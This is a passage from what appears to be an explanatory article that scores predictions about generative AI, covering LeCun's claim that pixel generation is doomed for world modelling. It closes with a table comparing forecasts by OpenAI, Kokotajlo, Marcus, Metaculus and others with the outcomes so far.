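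LeCun's phrase "doomed to failure" looks too strong. Google's Veo simulator models the world for action by generating pixels, and it ranked robot controllers well. He could still be right that this approach is wasteful, since V-JEPA 2 planned much faster than Cosmos. His forecast will hold up if robots that plan with abstract predictions outperform those that rely on generated video with the same computing power, and fail if the reverse happens.

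LeCun also made a much broader forecast while still at Meta. "The future of AI will not be generative AI," he said in Paris, according to heise online's *Meta's head of AI*. So far this has held up less well than his forecast about video, because the most capable systems of 2026 are still built around models that generate text. He set no date, though, so it could still prove right.

### Outcomes so far

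| Who | When | Claim | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 | Models will generate plausible images and video | Right |
| OpenAI | 2016 | Training generative models will give computers an understanding of the world | Largely right for text, unproven for pictures |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | AI assistants will play video games with their users by 2026 | Wrong as a product, though models can play some games |
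| Alexander | June 2022 | An image model will pass three of five prompts by June 2025 | Right: one passed all five |
| Vitor | June 2022 | Solving compositionality would take general AI | Lost the bet; Marcus disputes that the problem is solved |
| Metaculus | 2022–2023 | 90 percent chance that a model wins the bet in 2023 | Too optimistic |
| LeCun | February 2024 | Generating pixels is doomed as a way to model the world for action | Unsettled, probably too strong |
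| Marcus | 2025 | Failures of composition will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Planned Obsolescence | January 2026 | 80 percent chance of a coherent four-minute video from one prompt by the end of 2026 | Not clearly met by August, but on track |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 26 percent chance of a studio-quality film from one prompt by early 2028 | Not yet due |
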